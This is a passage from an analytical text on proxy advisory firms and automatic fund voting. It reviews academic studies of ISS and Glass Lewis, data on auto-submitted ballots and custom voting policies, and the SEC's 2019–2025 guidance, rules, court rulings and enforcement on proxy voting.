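If robo-voters seldom decide elections, it may seem harmless for a fund to copy its advisor. Malenko and Malenko (2019), in *Proxy Advisory Firms*, built a mathematical model in which it can do harm, because funds that buy advice stop doing research of their own. (Nadya Malenko also co-wrote the study of ISS's pay-vote cutoff.)

In the model, shareholders vote on a proposal that could raise or lower the company's value, and the majority decides. Each shareholder can pay for its own research, buy the advisor's recommendation, do both, or do neither. The research and the recommendation are both informative but sometimes wrong. A single advisor sets its fee to maximize its profit.

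Suppose eleven shareholders hold equal stakes, and each one's own research gives the right answer 70% of the time. If they all do research and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right about 92% of the time, because the vote goes wrong only if at least six of them are wrong. Now suppose an advisor who is right 80% of the time sells its recommendation for less than the research costs. Each shareholder can save money and cast a more accurate vote by buying it. But if all eleven buy it and follow it, they are all right or wrong together, so the company makes the right decision only 80% of the time. The result is the same if only six buy and follow it, since those six are a majority.

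A sole owner would take this loss into account. When there are many shareholders, each pays for its own research but all of them benefit from a better decision, so too many buy the advice. Malenko and Malenko conclude that, even if the fee is tiny, an advisor improves decisions only if its recommendations are precise enough. In the eleven-shareholder example, the advisor would have to be right more than 92% of the time.

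The fee doesn't solve the problem either. Shareholders can rely too much on poor advice because the advisor makes more money by selling it cheaply, even though companies would be better off if it cost too much to buy. They can also rely too little on very good advice, which should be as cheap as possible, because the advisor charges more and some shareholders go without it. Malenko and Malenko also show that some popular reforms, such as weakening the advisors' market power, can make decisions worse.

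How much this matters depends on what funds would do if they couldn't buy advice. The drop from 92% to 80% assumes that all eleven shareholders would otherwise do research. If ten of them would have voted with management without reading anything, there is little research to crowd out, and an advisor who is right 80% of the time might be a big improvement. This is a real possibility for small funds, which have little to gain from a better vote. The theory seems more worrying for mid-sized managers who could afford a few analysts but decide not to hire them.

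### Advised funds compared with informed funds

Nobody knows the right vote on each item, so we can't directly measure whether real advice is precise enough. *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?* (Matsusaka and Shu, 2022) instead tests whether funds that take advice vote the way funds do after reading about the company themselves. This comes close to testing whether recommendations are wrong by the investors' own standards, and it doesn't assume that every fund cares only about profit.

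Matsusaka and Shu treated a fund family as informed about a company if it had downloaded the company's proxy statement from Edgar, the SEC's online database of filings, before the meeting. Edgar's server logs contain partly masked internet addresses, which they decoded and matched to fund families. They inferred each family's advisor from its Form N-PX and got Glass Lewis's recommendations through a freedom-of-information request to a large public pension fund. Their data covered 6 million votes by 155 fund families from 2004 to 2017.

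For each item, they checked whether advice moved votes in the same direction as information. As an invented example, suppose 60% of the families with neither information nor advice support a proposal for an independent board chair, but only 40% of the informed families do. Information therefore lowers support. If 70% of ISS's customers support the proposal, ISS's advice moves votes in the opposite direction from information. If 50% of Glass Lewis's customers support it, Glass Lewis's advice moves votes in the same direction as information. Advice with no useful content should match the direction of information about half the time.

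ISS's advice matched it on 47% of items and Glass Lewis's on 54%. Both figures differ from 50% by more than chance would explain, and Matsusaka and Shu describe ISS's advice as "distorting". That seems a little strong, since the overall result is close to a coin toss for both firms. The test also ignores the size of each difference. Director elections supply about 86% of the votes, and where nearly everyone supports a director, the direction can depend on a handful of votes. This noise would pull both figures towards 50% even if the advice were quite good or bad. ISS did worse on some of the more disputed topics, such as proposals about companies' political lobbying, where its advice went against information 72% of the time.

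The informed families might have had different opinions to begin with. They were larger and owned bigger stakes. Only about 10% of the votes by families without an advisor followed a download. So Matsusaka and Shu also compared each family's votes in the same year at companies it had looked up and companies it hadn't. On nine of ten common types of proposal, families were still less supportive where they had read the proxy statement, though the differences were smaller. Matsusaka and Shu got similar results when they predicted who would be informed from the spring rush of meetings, which leaves families less time to look anything up.

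These checks make it fairly believable that reading changes votes. They are weaker evidence of how ISS's customers would have voted if they had read the same documents, because the comparison relies on families that chose not to use an advisor. If ISS's customers had different goals, the same information might have moved them the other way. A download is also an imperfect sign of attention, since a fund can get the same facts from a company's website or a Bloomberg terminal.

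In this sample, 16.5% of ISS's customers followed its recommendations more than 99% of the time. Matsusaka and Shu suggest that many funds pay for advice that serves them poorly because it comes with a cheap voting service and some regulatory protection. A small fund can rationally buy the package for those benefits and not care what the recommendations are.

Such customers would also give ISS room to please others. Socially responsible funds, which weigh environmental and social goals alongside returns, care a great deal about ISS's recommendations, partly because these decide how its less attentive customers vote. Matsusaka and Shu found that ISS's advice tended to move votes in the direction these funds preferred. They suspect that ISS slanted its advice to attract these funds, knowing that its other customers would stay as long as voting remained cheap. In a 2021 summary on the CLS Blue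 Sky Blog, they called this explanation provisional. ISS may instead hold stricter views on governance than the large funds that do their own research, which would produce much the same voting records.

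## Ballots submitted automatically on Glass Lewis's voting platform

Glass Lewis's voting platform, Viewpoint, logs the date each ballot was submitted, which helps show whether a person at the fund sent it. Edwin Hu, Nadya Malenko and Jonathon Zytnick used these dates in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* and a companion paper, *Shareholder Vote Timing* (2024).

The data cover 4.8 million ballots from 25,046 funds at 333 institutions, for US companies' meetings between 2011 and 2017. Each ballot contains one fund's votes on all the items at one meeting. Many of the "funds" are probably accounts that a manager runs for a single client. The average fund had a stake of about $1.9 million in each company it held. All the funds voted through Glass Lewis, so ISS's clients may behave differently, and voting habits may have changed since 2017.

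### How submission dates reveal automatic ballots

Glass Lewis's clients decide whether and when the platform should submit a ballot if nobody acts. Most funds chose four days before the meeting. Most of the others either had the platform submit their ballots as soon as the recommendations arrived or left auto-submission off.

Suppose the manufacturer with eleven items on its ballot meets on a Thursday. For most funds, the platform submits an untouched ballot on the Sunday before. If the ballot went in on the Friday or the Monday, somebody at the fund probably sent it. Hu and colleagues therefore classify a ballot as automatic if its submission date matches the fund's setting or falls four days before the meeting, and as manual otherwise. (For Monday meetings they use six days, because the voting deadline is the previous Friday.)

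By this measure, funds submitted 36% of ballots manually and the platform submitted the other 64%. The manual share is about 31% when the ballots are grouped by institution and meeting. That figure may be a better guide to how often somebody made a decision, because one person can submit ballots for dozens of funds at once.

The record of settings was a little unreliable. Hu and colleagues had it only for whole institutions, as of 2020, and some institutions reported several settings. Submissions also spike four days before the meeting at institutions recorded as submitting immediately or not using auto-submission. Hu and colleagues assume these ballots were automatic too. They are probably right, since it is hard to see why staff would keep picking the same day by hand, especially when it falls on a weekend.

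Funds that received only benchmark recommendations provide a check on the method. An untouched ballot from such a fund has to match the benchmark on every item, and 95.4% of the ballots classified as automatic did, compared with 74.5% of those classified as manual. The gap of 21 percentage points is still 17 to 19 points when the comparison is between ballots from the same fund.

Somebody must have changed the 4.6% of "automatic" ballots that departed from the benchmark, so the method misclassified some manual ballots as automatic. About 25.5% of manual ballots contained a change. If the misclassified ballots were changed about as often, then roughly 18% (4.6 ÷ 25.5) of the ballots counted as automatic were really manual. That would raise these funds' manual share from 21% to about 35%, so the true figure for all funds could also be noticeably higher than 36%.

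This check shows that the dates separate manual from automatic ballots fairly well, but it is weaker evidence that people who submitted by hand were paying attention. A fund on the benchmark can't depart from it unless somebody edits the ballot, so some gap between the two groups was bound to appear. About three-quarters of the manual ballots matched the benchmark on every item. Some of those may have come from analysts who read the proxy statement and agreed, and others from people hurrying through a backlog. An analyst could also read everything, agree, and let the platform submit the ballot.

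Manual submission also does not show whether the vote was good, because a fund that overrides a correct recommendation looks as attentive as one that catches a mistake.

### When a review is worth its cost

A 2023 draft, which still combined the two papers, includes a formula for how much a fund gains by reviewing an item:

P × s × σ × (1 − x)(n − x) / (n(n + 1))

P is the probability that the fund's vote is decisive, s is the value of its stake, and σ is the fraction of the company's value that depends on the decision. The variable x measures how far the fund's existing information settles the question, from 0 for a toss-up to 1 for certainty. The higher n is, starting from 1, the less a review can be expected to add.

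A decisive vote could change the value of the stake by s × σ, but the vote is decisive only with probability P, so the most the fund can expect to gain from voting correctly is P × s × σ. The remaining fraction in the formula is the share of that gain the fund can expect from a review. It equals 1/(n + 1) for a toss-up, falls as x rises, and reaches zero at x = 1 because a review can't change the vote there.

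In an invented example, n = 4, P = 0.001, σ = 5%, and a review takes $50 of an analyst's time. With a $50 million stake, P × s × σ is $2,500. A toss-up has a fraction of 1/5, so reviewing it is worth $500. If the fund is nearly certain, with x = 0.9, the fraction is 0.1 × 3.1 ÷ 20 = 0.0155.

| Fund's stake | Gain from reviewing a toss-up (x = 0) | Gain from reviewing a near-certain item (x = 0.9) |
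|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $500 | $39 |
| $2 million | $20 | $1.55 |

Only the toss-up at the $50 million stake is worth spending $50 to review. The fund should review a toss-up only if its stake is at least $5 million, and the near-certain item only if its stake is at least about $65 million. The average fund in the data has stakes of $1.9 million, so it would review nothing if it considered only its own benefit.

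An institution can spread one review over all of its funds. Across those funds, the average institution had about $13 million in each company it held, enough for a toss-up in this example, but the median institution had only $3.4 million. The formula also counts gains to the fund's investors, and a manager who collects 0.1% a year in fees would get 50 cents of the $500. So even when a review is worthwhile by the formula, the manager may need some other motive to do it, such as its reputation or legal duty.

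The 2026 version of the paper uses a different model, but P and s play the same role. A fund checks every recommendation if its research is cheap relative to P × s, and none if it is expensive. If the cost is in between, the fund checks only recommendations to vote against a proposal, so it never catches a mistaken recommendation to vote in favor.

### More manual voting at contentious meetings

Under both models, funds should submit more ballots by hand when a vote is close or important. Hu and colleagues tested this by comparing each fund's ballots at contentious meetings with its ballots at other companies in the same year and at the same company in other years. On average, funds submitted about 35% of the ballots in this comparison by hand. That share was 5.7 percentage points higher when Glass Lewis opposed management on at least one item, and 1.7 points higher when ISS did. It was 2.8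 points higher at meetings linked to an activist campaign and 13.4 points higher at special meetings, which companies hold outside the annual schedule.

Except for special meetings, these increases are modest, perhaps partly because "contentious" is a loose label here. A single unpopular director is enough to make a meeting contentious, and Glass Lewis opposed management on at least one item at 44% of meetings.

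The size of a fund's stake mattered surprisingly little, given that a stake ten times larger makes a review ten times more valuable in the formula. Among a fund's companies in the same year, a tenfold larger stake went with a manual rate only about 3 percentage points higher. The difference was less than 1 point after also accounting for the fund's usual habits at each company. This may be because a central team at the institution usually decides how to vote, so the decision doesn't depend on any one fund's stake.

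Hu and colleagues also studied companies that had exactly one contentious meeting of a given type during the period. They compared a fund's manual voting at such a company before and after that meeting, using the fund's ballots at companies with no such meeting to account for general changes in its voting habits. Manual voting rose sharply at the contentious meeting and had not been rising beforehand. It stayed higher in later years after special meetings and meetings where ISS had opposed management.

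So the increase probably comes from the events, not from funds that were becoming more attentive anyway. But the funds may not be responding to the advisor. If ISS opposes a pay plan because the chief executive got a huge bonus in a bad year, a fund may look at the ballot because it read about the bonus in the newspaper.

### Custom policies as review done in advance

About 80% of the funds received custom recommendations. They belonged to 55% of the institutions, mostly the larger ones, and held about 76% of the shares that Glass Lewis's clients voted. ISS's figure for 2022 was 86%, about the same as in 2018.

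A custom policy often starts as the investor's own voting guidelines. Glass Lewis's standard policy opposes a director who sits on more than five boards, and a client might raise that limit to six. Other rules have several conditions. The standard policy might oppose the chair of the nominating committee, which selects board candidates, if the board has too few women. A client could apply that rule only to companies whose share returns trail their peers', and vote against the chair of the board instead if the committee chair isn't up for election. Glass Lewis staff encode the rules in software and help the client audit the results, so the client relies partly on its vendor to check them.

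Hu and colleagues could not see the custom recommendations, but they used automatic ballots to infer how often these differed from the benchmark. For funds with custom policies, only 74.5% of automatic ballots matched the benchmark on every item, compared with 95.4% for the other funds. At meetings with environmental or social proposals from shareholders, 58.6% matched. The rate varies a lot among clients, some of whom make only a few small changes to the standard policy. At institutions with what Glass Lewis calls low customization, about 91% of automatic ballots matched.

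Studies that treat disagreement with an advisor as a sign of independent research can misclassify funds whose ballots are submitted automatically under a custom policy. Suppose a fund casts 100 ballots with eleven items each, and on 25 of those ballots its custom policy differs from the benchmark on one item. The fund then agrees with the benchmark on 1,075 of 1,100 items, or 97.7%. A researcher using the 99% cutoff would call it an active voter, even if the platform submitted every ballot without anyone at the fund looking at it.

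Hu and colleagues call this use of custom policies "substitution" because the fund's rules replace attention to particular votes. Among funds that submitted fewer than 10% of their ballots by hand, those with custom policies departed from the benchmark on roughly 20% of ballots, compared with about 5% for the others. With a custom policy, a fund can depart from the benchmark automatically instead of having to notice an item and change the vote.

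Whether that is a loss of scrutiny depends on how well the rule fits the case. If a nominee has already agreed to leave the sixth board next month, a person would probably see that the five-board rule shouldn't apply, but an automatic ballot would go out unchanged.

It is harder to show that custom policies cause funds to review less. Funds with custom policies submitted more ballots by hand than other funds, probably because investors who care about voting are more likely to pay for a custom policy. To reduce this problem, Hu and colleagues compared funds at the same institution and found that those with custom policies were 14 percentage points less likely to submit a ballot by hand. But only eight institutions had both kinds of fund, and Hu and colleagues advise against giving this result much weight.

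The likely explanation is that the central team at an investment firm reviews ballots for most of its funds together. A fund with unusual goals, such as an environmental fund at an otherwise conventional firm, would require the team to research every vote a second time. Giving that fund its own policy and letting the platform submit its ballots takes much less work.

### Alerts and redirected attention

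A custom policy could also lead a fund to review some items more closely. Rules for routine items leave more time for mergers and contested elections. A client with a custom policy can also ask the platform for detailed alerts, such as a flag on environmental proposals at companies where it has a large stake. Clients on the benchmark can set only basic alerts, such as one for whenever Glass Lewis opposes management.

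Glass Lewis (2020) described other controls in a letter to the SEC. The platform notifies clients when a ballot is ready, and they can block its submission until authorized staff approve it. They can also change a submitted vote until the deadline. Glass Lewis wrote that clients "often" change their preliminary ballots, but it was arguing against new regulation and had reason to stress its clients' diligence. Among funds that received only the benchmark, about 9% of ballots differed from it.

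Clients with a custom policy can also see the benchmark recommendation, so a disagreement between it and their custom recommendation can serve as an alert. Hu and colleagues show this in a model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Glass Lewis's benchmark recommendation is to vote against a busy director because the firm considers the director a poor monitor of management, and such judgments are right 80% of the time. Electing a good monitor is worth 1 to the fund, and electing a bad one is worth −1. The fund also gains 0.62 from electing the director if the board oversees environmental risks, which half of boards do.

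Without a custom policy, the fund votes against the director by default. In 20% of cases, a review would show that the director is a good monitor, and the fund would then gain 1.31 on average by switching its vote (1 plus half of 0.62). So the review is worth 0.2 × 1.31, or about 0.26.

Under the fund's custom policy, Glass Lewis checks whether the board oversees environmental issues. If it doesn't, both recommendations are to vote against the director, and a review is worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. If it does, the custom recommendation is to vote for the director, but the average gain is only 0.02, because the fund has a 20% chance of gaining 1.62 and an 80% chance of losing 0.38. The fund's default vote is then probably wrong, and a review would avoid the 0.38 loss in 80% of cases, which is worth about 0.30.

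If a review costs 0.28 on the same scale, the fund would review this director only if it had a custom policy and the two recommendations disagreed.

With a benchmark that is right 80% of the time, this effect occurs only if the fund values environmental oversight at between 0.60 and about 0.67. Below that range, the custom recommendation never differs from the benchmark. Above it, the fund values environmental oversight so highly that a review is worth less than it was without the policy. Explicit alerts and time saved on routine items don't depend on such a narrow range, so they seem more likely to matter in practice. The data don't show which alerts clients set.

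The figures are the percentages of ballots that funds submitted by hand, and they differ a great deal between the groups. "Tailored" policies are written for one client, and "ready-made" policies come from Glass Lewis's own menu.

| Type of meeting | Benchmark only | Tailored policy | Ready-made policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meetings | 21% | 40% | 4% |
| Glass Lewis opposes management | 22% | 46% | 5% |
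| Special meeting | 23% | 48% | 7% |
| Linked to an activist | 21% | 56% | 6% |

Funds on the benchmark policy hardly reacted to contentious meetings. After accounting for each fund's usual behavior, they reacted a little to Glass Lewis's opposition to management and to special meetings, but showed no detectable reaction to ISS's opposition or to activists. Funds with custom policies reacted more in every case, by about 2 percentage points for ISS's opposition, 5 for Glass Lewis's, 4 for activists and 12 for special meetings.

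This fits the idea that custom policies redirect attention, but it could also mean that attentive investors are the ones who buy them. Hu and colleagues partly address this by comparing funds that submitted the same overall share of ballots by hand. Among these, funds with custom policies still concentrated their manual ballots more on contentious meetings. But funds with the same manual rate can differ greatly in staff and goals, and a fund with a skilled voting team might both write a policy and know which meetings to examine.

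A before-and-after comparison would help, but Glass Lewis had not kept records of its clients' earlier policy status, so Hu and colleagues had to classify funds by their status in 2022, years after the votes. This is probably not a serious problem, because only one institution changed its status between 2020 and 2022, and the gap between the two groups' automatic ballots already existed at the start of the data.

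Custom policies may therefore lead some funds to review important votes more closely, but the evidence doesn't establish that they do. If they do, banning auto-submission, which US regulators have considered, could reduce research on the votes where research is most useful.

### Ready-made policies

Only 1.4% of the funds used a ready-made policy, but they are a useful case because their votes look independent. They chose from five policies. Four were designed for Catholic investors, investors concerned with environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, public pension funds, and union-linked pension funds (the "Taft-Hartley" policy). The fifth was designed for votes on employment practices in Northern Ireland (the "MacBride" policy). A ready-made policy costs less than a tailored one, and the client doesn't have to write any rules.

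These policies can differ a lot from the benchmark. According to Glass Lewis's published figures, it opposed 2.1% of directors under its benchmark policy and 18.5% under its policy for public pension funds. It supported about half of shareholder proposals under the benchmark and 82% under the pension policy. Only about half of the automatic ballots from funds with ready-made policies matched the benchmark on every item, and about a third did when the meeting included an environmental or social proposal.

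These funds would look like some of Glass Lewis's most independent clients if judged by their disagreement with its benchmark, but they submitted just 4% of their ballots by hand. They also held shares in about twice as many companies as other funds, so reviewing every ballot would have taken them more work.

The European Corporate Governance Institute, a research network, views custom policies more favorably. Its paper *Custom proxy advice and the architecture of shareholder voice* calls them "expressions of strategy" and not passive defaults, but they can be both. A union pension fund that picks the Taft-Hartley policy has made a real choice, and its votes may serve its members better than the benchmark policy would, but it then approves nearly all the resulting recommendations automatically. This pattern may become more common, since large asset managers now let individual investors choose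 from similar menus of policies.

### Which companies' filings investors open

Submission dates don't show whether anyone read about a company before voting. *Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance* (Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry, 2019) measured reading more directly with the SEC's Edgar server logs, as Matsusaka and Shu did. It covers 89 mutual fund families and 7,993 meetings of 1,565 companies from 2011 to 2017. For each meeting, Iliev and colleagues counted how often a family opened the company's proxy statements and any other filings the same computer opened that day. The count began 30 days before the company released its new proxy statement.

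Before Apple's annual meeting on March 10, 2015, for example, Vanguard's computers requested Apple's governance filings eight times on one day about two weeks ahead, and five times on another day a week later. Few companies get that much attention. The five largest fund families opened governance filings for 29% of the companies they owned. Counting each company once per year, none of the 89 families opened the proxy statement in 5% of cases, only one did in 17%, and more than ten did in 6%.

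Stakes mattered much more here than they did for manual submission. Families did 178% more research on a company when their holding in it was one standard deviation larger. They also did more research on large companies and those with poor recent performance. They did less on companies with entrenched managers, such as those where shareholders can replace only some of the directors each year, perhaps because a vote is less likely to change anything there. This pattern is close to what the attention formula predicts. The results may differ from the Glass Lewis data because stakes were measured across a whole family instead of a single fund, or because submitting a ballot takes seconds while reading a proxy statement can take hours.

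Lack of time also mattered. More than half of the meetings take place in the spring, and fund families did 7.4% less research on those than on others. The drop was larger for index funds, which own nearly every company and so have the most votes to cast in those months. A 7.4% drop is fairly small for such a busy season, so workload alone probably doesn't explain why so many filings go unread.

Like Matsusaka and Shu's data, these logs miss anything a family read outside Edgar. Iliev and colleagues tried to exclude investors who get their filings elsewhere by including only families that looked up at least 1% of their portfolio on Edgar each quarter. That rule also excludes families that read nothing, so robo-voters are probably missing from the sample.

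At meetings with a single controversial item, fund families that did more research disagreed with ISS more often. We would expect this if reading leads people to reject some recommendations. But a fund might also decide to override ISS first and then open the filing to prepare its reasons.

The Glass Lewis data are anonymous, so Hu and colleagues could not match their investors to the Edgar logs. Matching them would have shown how many manual ballots followed a visit to the company's filings. It is therefore unknown how many of the 36% of ballots that funds submitted by hand came from someone who had read anything beyond the recommendation.

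### The end of Glass Lewis's benchmark

In October 2025, Glass Lewis decided to drop its benchmark and offer only customized advice. In the 2011–2017 data, about 20% of funds and 45% of institutions relied on the benchmark alone. Such clients will have to write their own policy, choose a ready-made one, or get their advice elsewhere.

The change should make it harder for one recommendation to move a large block of votes, but it won't necessarily lead to more review. Small clients have little reason to pay for a tailored policy, and many may take the ready-made policy that seems closest to their views. Clients who were already on ready-made policies submitted far fewer ballots by hand than clients on the benchmark policy. But they were an unusual group with strong views and large portfolios, so former benchmark clients may not behave the same way.

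Clients also have more voting policies to choose from than they did in 2017. In 2023 Glass Lewis added one called "Corporate Governance Focused", which tends to follow management, including on environmental and social issues. A client that used to accept the benchmark automatically could choose this policy and automatically accept management's position instead.

Clients who already have custom policies may also lose a reason to look at an item again, since disagreement between their own rules and the benchmark gives them one. Without a benchmark, they would need another recommendation to compare with, such as management's or a second advisor's.

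## US rules meant to make investors review proxy advice

Since 2019 the SEC has tried several times to get managers to review proxy advice before they vote. It has mostly told managers what to consider instead of regulating the voting platforms. It considered requiring the platforms to stop submitting some ballots automatically, but decided against it.

### The duty to investigate

In August 2019 the SEC voted 3–2 along party lines to issue new guidance for managers, according to Nixon Peabody's *New SEC investment proxy voting guidance* (2019). The commission wrote in *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019) that managers should investigate enough to avoid voting on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". Managers who use a proxy advisor could check a sample of the pre-populated votes before the platform casts them. They could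 also set up a procedure for information that arrives late, such as a company's reply to the advisor, and study highly contested items more closely. The commission also wanted managers to look into the advisor, including its staff, methods, conflicts of interest and errors.

The commission gave managers less assurance about conflicts of interest than its staff had in the 2004 letters. It said that following a third party's recommendation might reduce a manager's conflict, but the manager still had to vote in the client's best interest, disclose the conflict and get the client's informed consent.

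The guidance left room for a good deal of automatic voting. Most of the specific steps were suggestions, and the commission said there were other ways to comply. The commission also let a client agree, after full disclosure, that the manager would vote with management by default unless the manager decided that another vote served the client better.

Sampling is the suggestion that bears most directly on pre-populated ballots. It is a decent way to discover a broken voting rule but a poor way to catch isolated errors. Suppose a platform fills in 10,000 votes for a manager, and 100 of them are wrong by the manager's own standards. If staff check 50 votes at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding even one mistake. If a badly coded rule makes 5% of the votes wrong, the chance is about 92%. Unless the sample turns up a problem, the other 9,950 votes are cast as the platform filled them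 in.

### Whether to switch off auto-submission

US law regulates anyone who "solicits" shareholders' votes, and the SEC took the view that voting advice generally counts as solicitation. Proxy advisors avoided the law's filing requirements by relying on exemptions. In November 2019, the SEC's *Amendments to Exemptions From the Proxy Rules for Proxy Voting Advice* proposed that advisors could keep the exemptions only if they disclosed conflicts of interest and let companies review and respond to the advice.

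A company's response is of little use if platforms have already submitted their clients' ballots. The commission therefore asked whether platforms should stop submitting ballots automatically once a company had responded, or submit them only after the client had opened the response or confirmed its votes. It also considered more broadly disabling pre-population and automatic submission. Paul Rose, a law professor at Ohio State University, quotes these questions in a study of robo-voting for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

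Requiring a client to confirm its votes would not have guaranteed a review, because staff can click a confirmation button without reading anything. Making clients open the company's response seems a little better, because they would at least have the company's argument in front of them.

The commission dropped the idea in its final rule of July 2020. As Rose recounts, it accepted that disabling auto-submission could make clients more likely to consider a company's response before voting. But it thought disabling it could cause "timing pressures and other logistical challenges" and raise clients' costs, so it decided to wait and see how practice developed.

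The commission also exempted custom recommendations from the procedure for company responses, partly because most of the research behind them is also in the benchmark advice. This is a good argument when the advisor has a fact wrong, since the same error would probably appear in both. It is weaker when the client's own rule produces an unreasonable recommendation, because the company might never see it.

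In companion guidance for managers, the SEC (2020) addressed cases where a company replies to the proxy advice after the platform has filled in the votes but before the deadline. It said that a manager who learned of such a reply would probably have to consider it before voting. The commission also suggested that managers tell clients how much they use automated voting and what they do when new information arrives late.

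For example, under the State Street policy that Rose quotes, ISS fills in the firm's ballots and automatically submits most routine votes shortly before the deadline. If State Street's voting team learns of important new information in time, it decides whether to change the votes. But an inattentive manager may never learn that a company has replied, so the guidance on late replies probably helps mainly those managers who were already paying attention.

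### The 2022 reversal and the court rulings

The full rule was not due to take effect until the 2022 proxy season, the spring months when most companies hold their meetings. Before then, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement on the matters it covered, according to KMK Law's *Securities Snapshot*. In 2022 the commission rescinded most of the 2020 changes, according to Weil's *SEC Partially Rescinds Its Rules*. The only significant condition left was that advisors disclose material conflicts of interest, according to Carlton Fields' *Proxy Advisers Win by a Nose, Eclipse Conflict Disclosure Requirement*. The response procedure was never properly enforced, so no one knows whether it would have changed how clients voted.

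Business groups sued to restore the 2020 conditions. Two district courts sided with the SEC, as Labaton's *Investor Alert Courts Siding With SEC Regarding Proxy Advice Reform* reported, but a federal appeals court overturned one of those rulings in 2024.

ISS had meanwhile sued over whether the SEC could treat voting advice as solicitation. A district judge ruled for ISS in February 2024, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed on July 1, 2025 (Cahill, *D.C. Circuit Invalidates SEC's Proxy Advisor Disclosure Rule*, 2025). The court reasoned that to solicit means to try to persuade somebody to do something, so ISS does not solicit a client's vote by supplying a recommendation the client asked for (Stradley Ronon, *D.C. Circuit Decision Limits SEC Regulatory Reach Over Proxy Advisory Firms*).

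The SEC framed its 2019 idea about auto-submission as a condition on exemptions from the solicitation rules. If advice is not solicitation, advisors don't need the exemptions, so the commission would probably need a different legal basis for a ban. The rules for advisors largely did not survive, but the guidance to managers did because the ruling did not affect managers' own duty to their clients, which comes from a different statute.

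### A manager that always voted with management

In September 2022 the SEC penalized an investment manager, Toews Corporation, for voting automatically, although Toews had followed company management and not a proxy advisor. Toews had told a voting service to support every management proposal and oppose every shareholder proposal. According to the SEC (2022), the service did so at more than 200 meetings between January 2017 and January 2022, and Toews reviewed none of the proxy materials. Toews paid a $150,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

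The case is unusually clear evidence of nominal approval because the SEC had the standing instruction itself and didn't need to infer the practice from how often Toews agreed with management.

Two of the commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They worried that people would take the order to mean that a standing instruction can never be in a client's best interest, according to Seward & Kissel (2022). They were especially concerned about the cost to smaller managers, who make up most of the industry. This concern is reasonable because a review can easily cost a small fund more than its vote is worth.

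But the order doesn't seem to rule out standing instructions. The 2019 guidance allows a client to agree to one, and the SEC faulted Toews for never checking whether its instruction suited its clients. According to Ropes & Gray's *Dan O'Connor and George Raine Discuss SEC Proxy Voting Practices* (2022), the SEC also asserted that Toews had departed from the voting practices it disclosed. A manager could probably comply by examining a standing instruction carefully, getting clients' informed consent and reviewing the instruction from time to time, and still leave most ballots unread.

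The size of the penalty may also matter. If a review takes two hours per meeting and an analyst costs $100 an hour, reviewing 200 meetings would cost $40,000. An investment firm that cared only about money would skip the reviews unless it saw at least a 27% chance of a $150,000 penalty. This leaves out legal fees and damage to the firm's reputation, which could easily cost more than the penalty.

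### Two counts of robo-voters

If the SEC's measures worked, fewer institutions should have followed their advisor on nearly every vote after 2019. Two advocacy-minded reports seem to provide counts from before and after the change. Timothy Doyle (2018) wrote the earlier one for the American Council for Capital Formation (ACCF), a pro-business policy group in Washington. He counted 175 asset managers that had agreed with ISS more than 95% of the time, including 82 that had agreed 99% of the time. Rose counted 114 institutions that followed ISS or Glass Lewis in 2020.

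Both reports used voting records from the data firm Proxy Insight, but they define a robo-voter so differently that the count of 114 can't be compared with the earlier 175 or 82.

| | Doyle | Rose |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor followed | ISS only | ISS or Glass Lewis |
| Agreement required | 95% (175 managers) or 99% (82 managers) | 99.5% (114 institutions) |
| Recommendations counted | All | Only those to vote "for" |
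| Period | Up to six years, to October 2018 | 2020, compared with 2019 |
| Assets managed | $5.0 trillion or $1.3 trillion | $5.0 trillion |

Pooling several years can hide a recent change. If a manager cast the same number of votes each year, and followed ISS on all of them for five years and on 80% in the sixth, its average agreement would be about 97%. It would still be among the 175 even though it had stopped robo-voting.

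Rose's use of "for" recommendations is a bigger problem. A fund could study every recommendation to vote against something, override half of them, and still count as a robo-voter because it followed every "for" recommendation. Hu and colleagues' model predicts that some funds will behave this way. A fund that voted "for" on everything without reading anything, including ISS's advice, would also score 100%.

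The American Council for Capital Formation (ACCF) count is more informative than a simple agreement rate because it separates management's proposals from shareholders' proposals, which are often more disputed. The 82 managers matched ISS 99% of the time on each type. Frank Placenti, a corporate lawyer whose paper the ACCF commissioned, takes this consistency as a sign that managers had outsourced their decisions. It does make robo-voting more likely, but a manager with a policy very close to ISS's would produce the same pattern. The ACCF's press release, *Robo-Voting Confirmed*, went too far in describing the findings as proof of causation.

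The American Council for Capital Formation (ACCF) and the Manhattan Institute, which published the two reports, both wanted closer oversight of proxy advisors. The ACCF called the advisors "quasi-regulators" and urged the SEC to examine their role. Rose argued for continued regulatory scrutiny and had earlier proposed that managers disclose how often they agree with their advisor and what share of recommendations they review. The summary of the ACCF's report, *The Realities of Robo-Voting*, leads with the looser 95% cutoff, which more than doubles the number of managers counted and nearly quadruples the assets. Neither report's summary names the donors who paid for the work.

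### Whether scrutiny rose

Rose also compared 2020 with 2019 using his own definition, which avoids the mismatch with the ACCF count. The number of robo-voters fell 5.8%, from about 121 to 114. He suggests the SEC's rulemaking may have prompted managers to pay more attention, but warns that the trend might not last. Most of the 2020 votes were cast before the July rule, so any effect would have to come from the 2019 guidance or from managers preparing for the rule.

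Even this small drop may not be real. Rose lists 33 institutions that newly counted as robo-voters in 2020, three that followed their advisor in both years but cast enough votes to qualify only in 2020, and 24 that stopped being robo-voters. Those changes would raise the total by 12. For the total to fall by seven, about 19 other institutions must have left the count for some other reason. If Proxy Insight lacked their 2020 votes, the drop is not evidence of any change in scrutiny.

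Of the 33 new robo-voters, 25 had changed their voting policy to match an advisor's. One of Rose's examples is the Chicago manager Segall Bryant & Hamill, which rewrote its policy in 2020 to say that it follows ISS's guidelines on most issues and reviews ISS's independence and guidelines every year. Its agreement with ISS increased from 97.2% to 99.7%. The new policy explained the delegation better and included a yearly check on the advisor, both of which the SEC had encouraged. So a manager may follow the SEC's guidance more closely in its written policy while reviewing fewer individual votes.

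At Fisher Investments, by contrast, agreement with ISS fell from 99.8% to 97.3% after the firm revised its policies to meet European rules. Rose sees the drop as a possible effect of regulation. It could be, but a few new custom rules would also lower the agreement rate without anyone reading more ballots. Small changes can move a manager across the cutoff for robo-voting. RMB Capital became a "new" robo-voter when its agreement rose from 99.4% to 99.9%, but under the ACCF's 99% standard it would have been one in both years.

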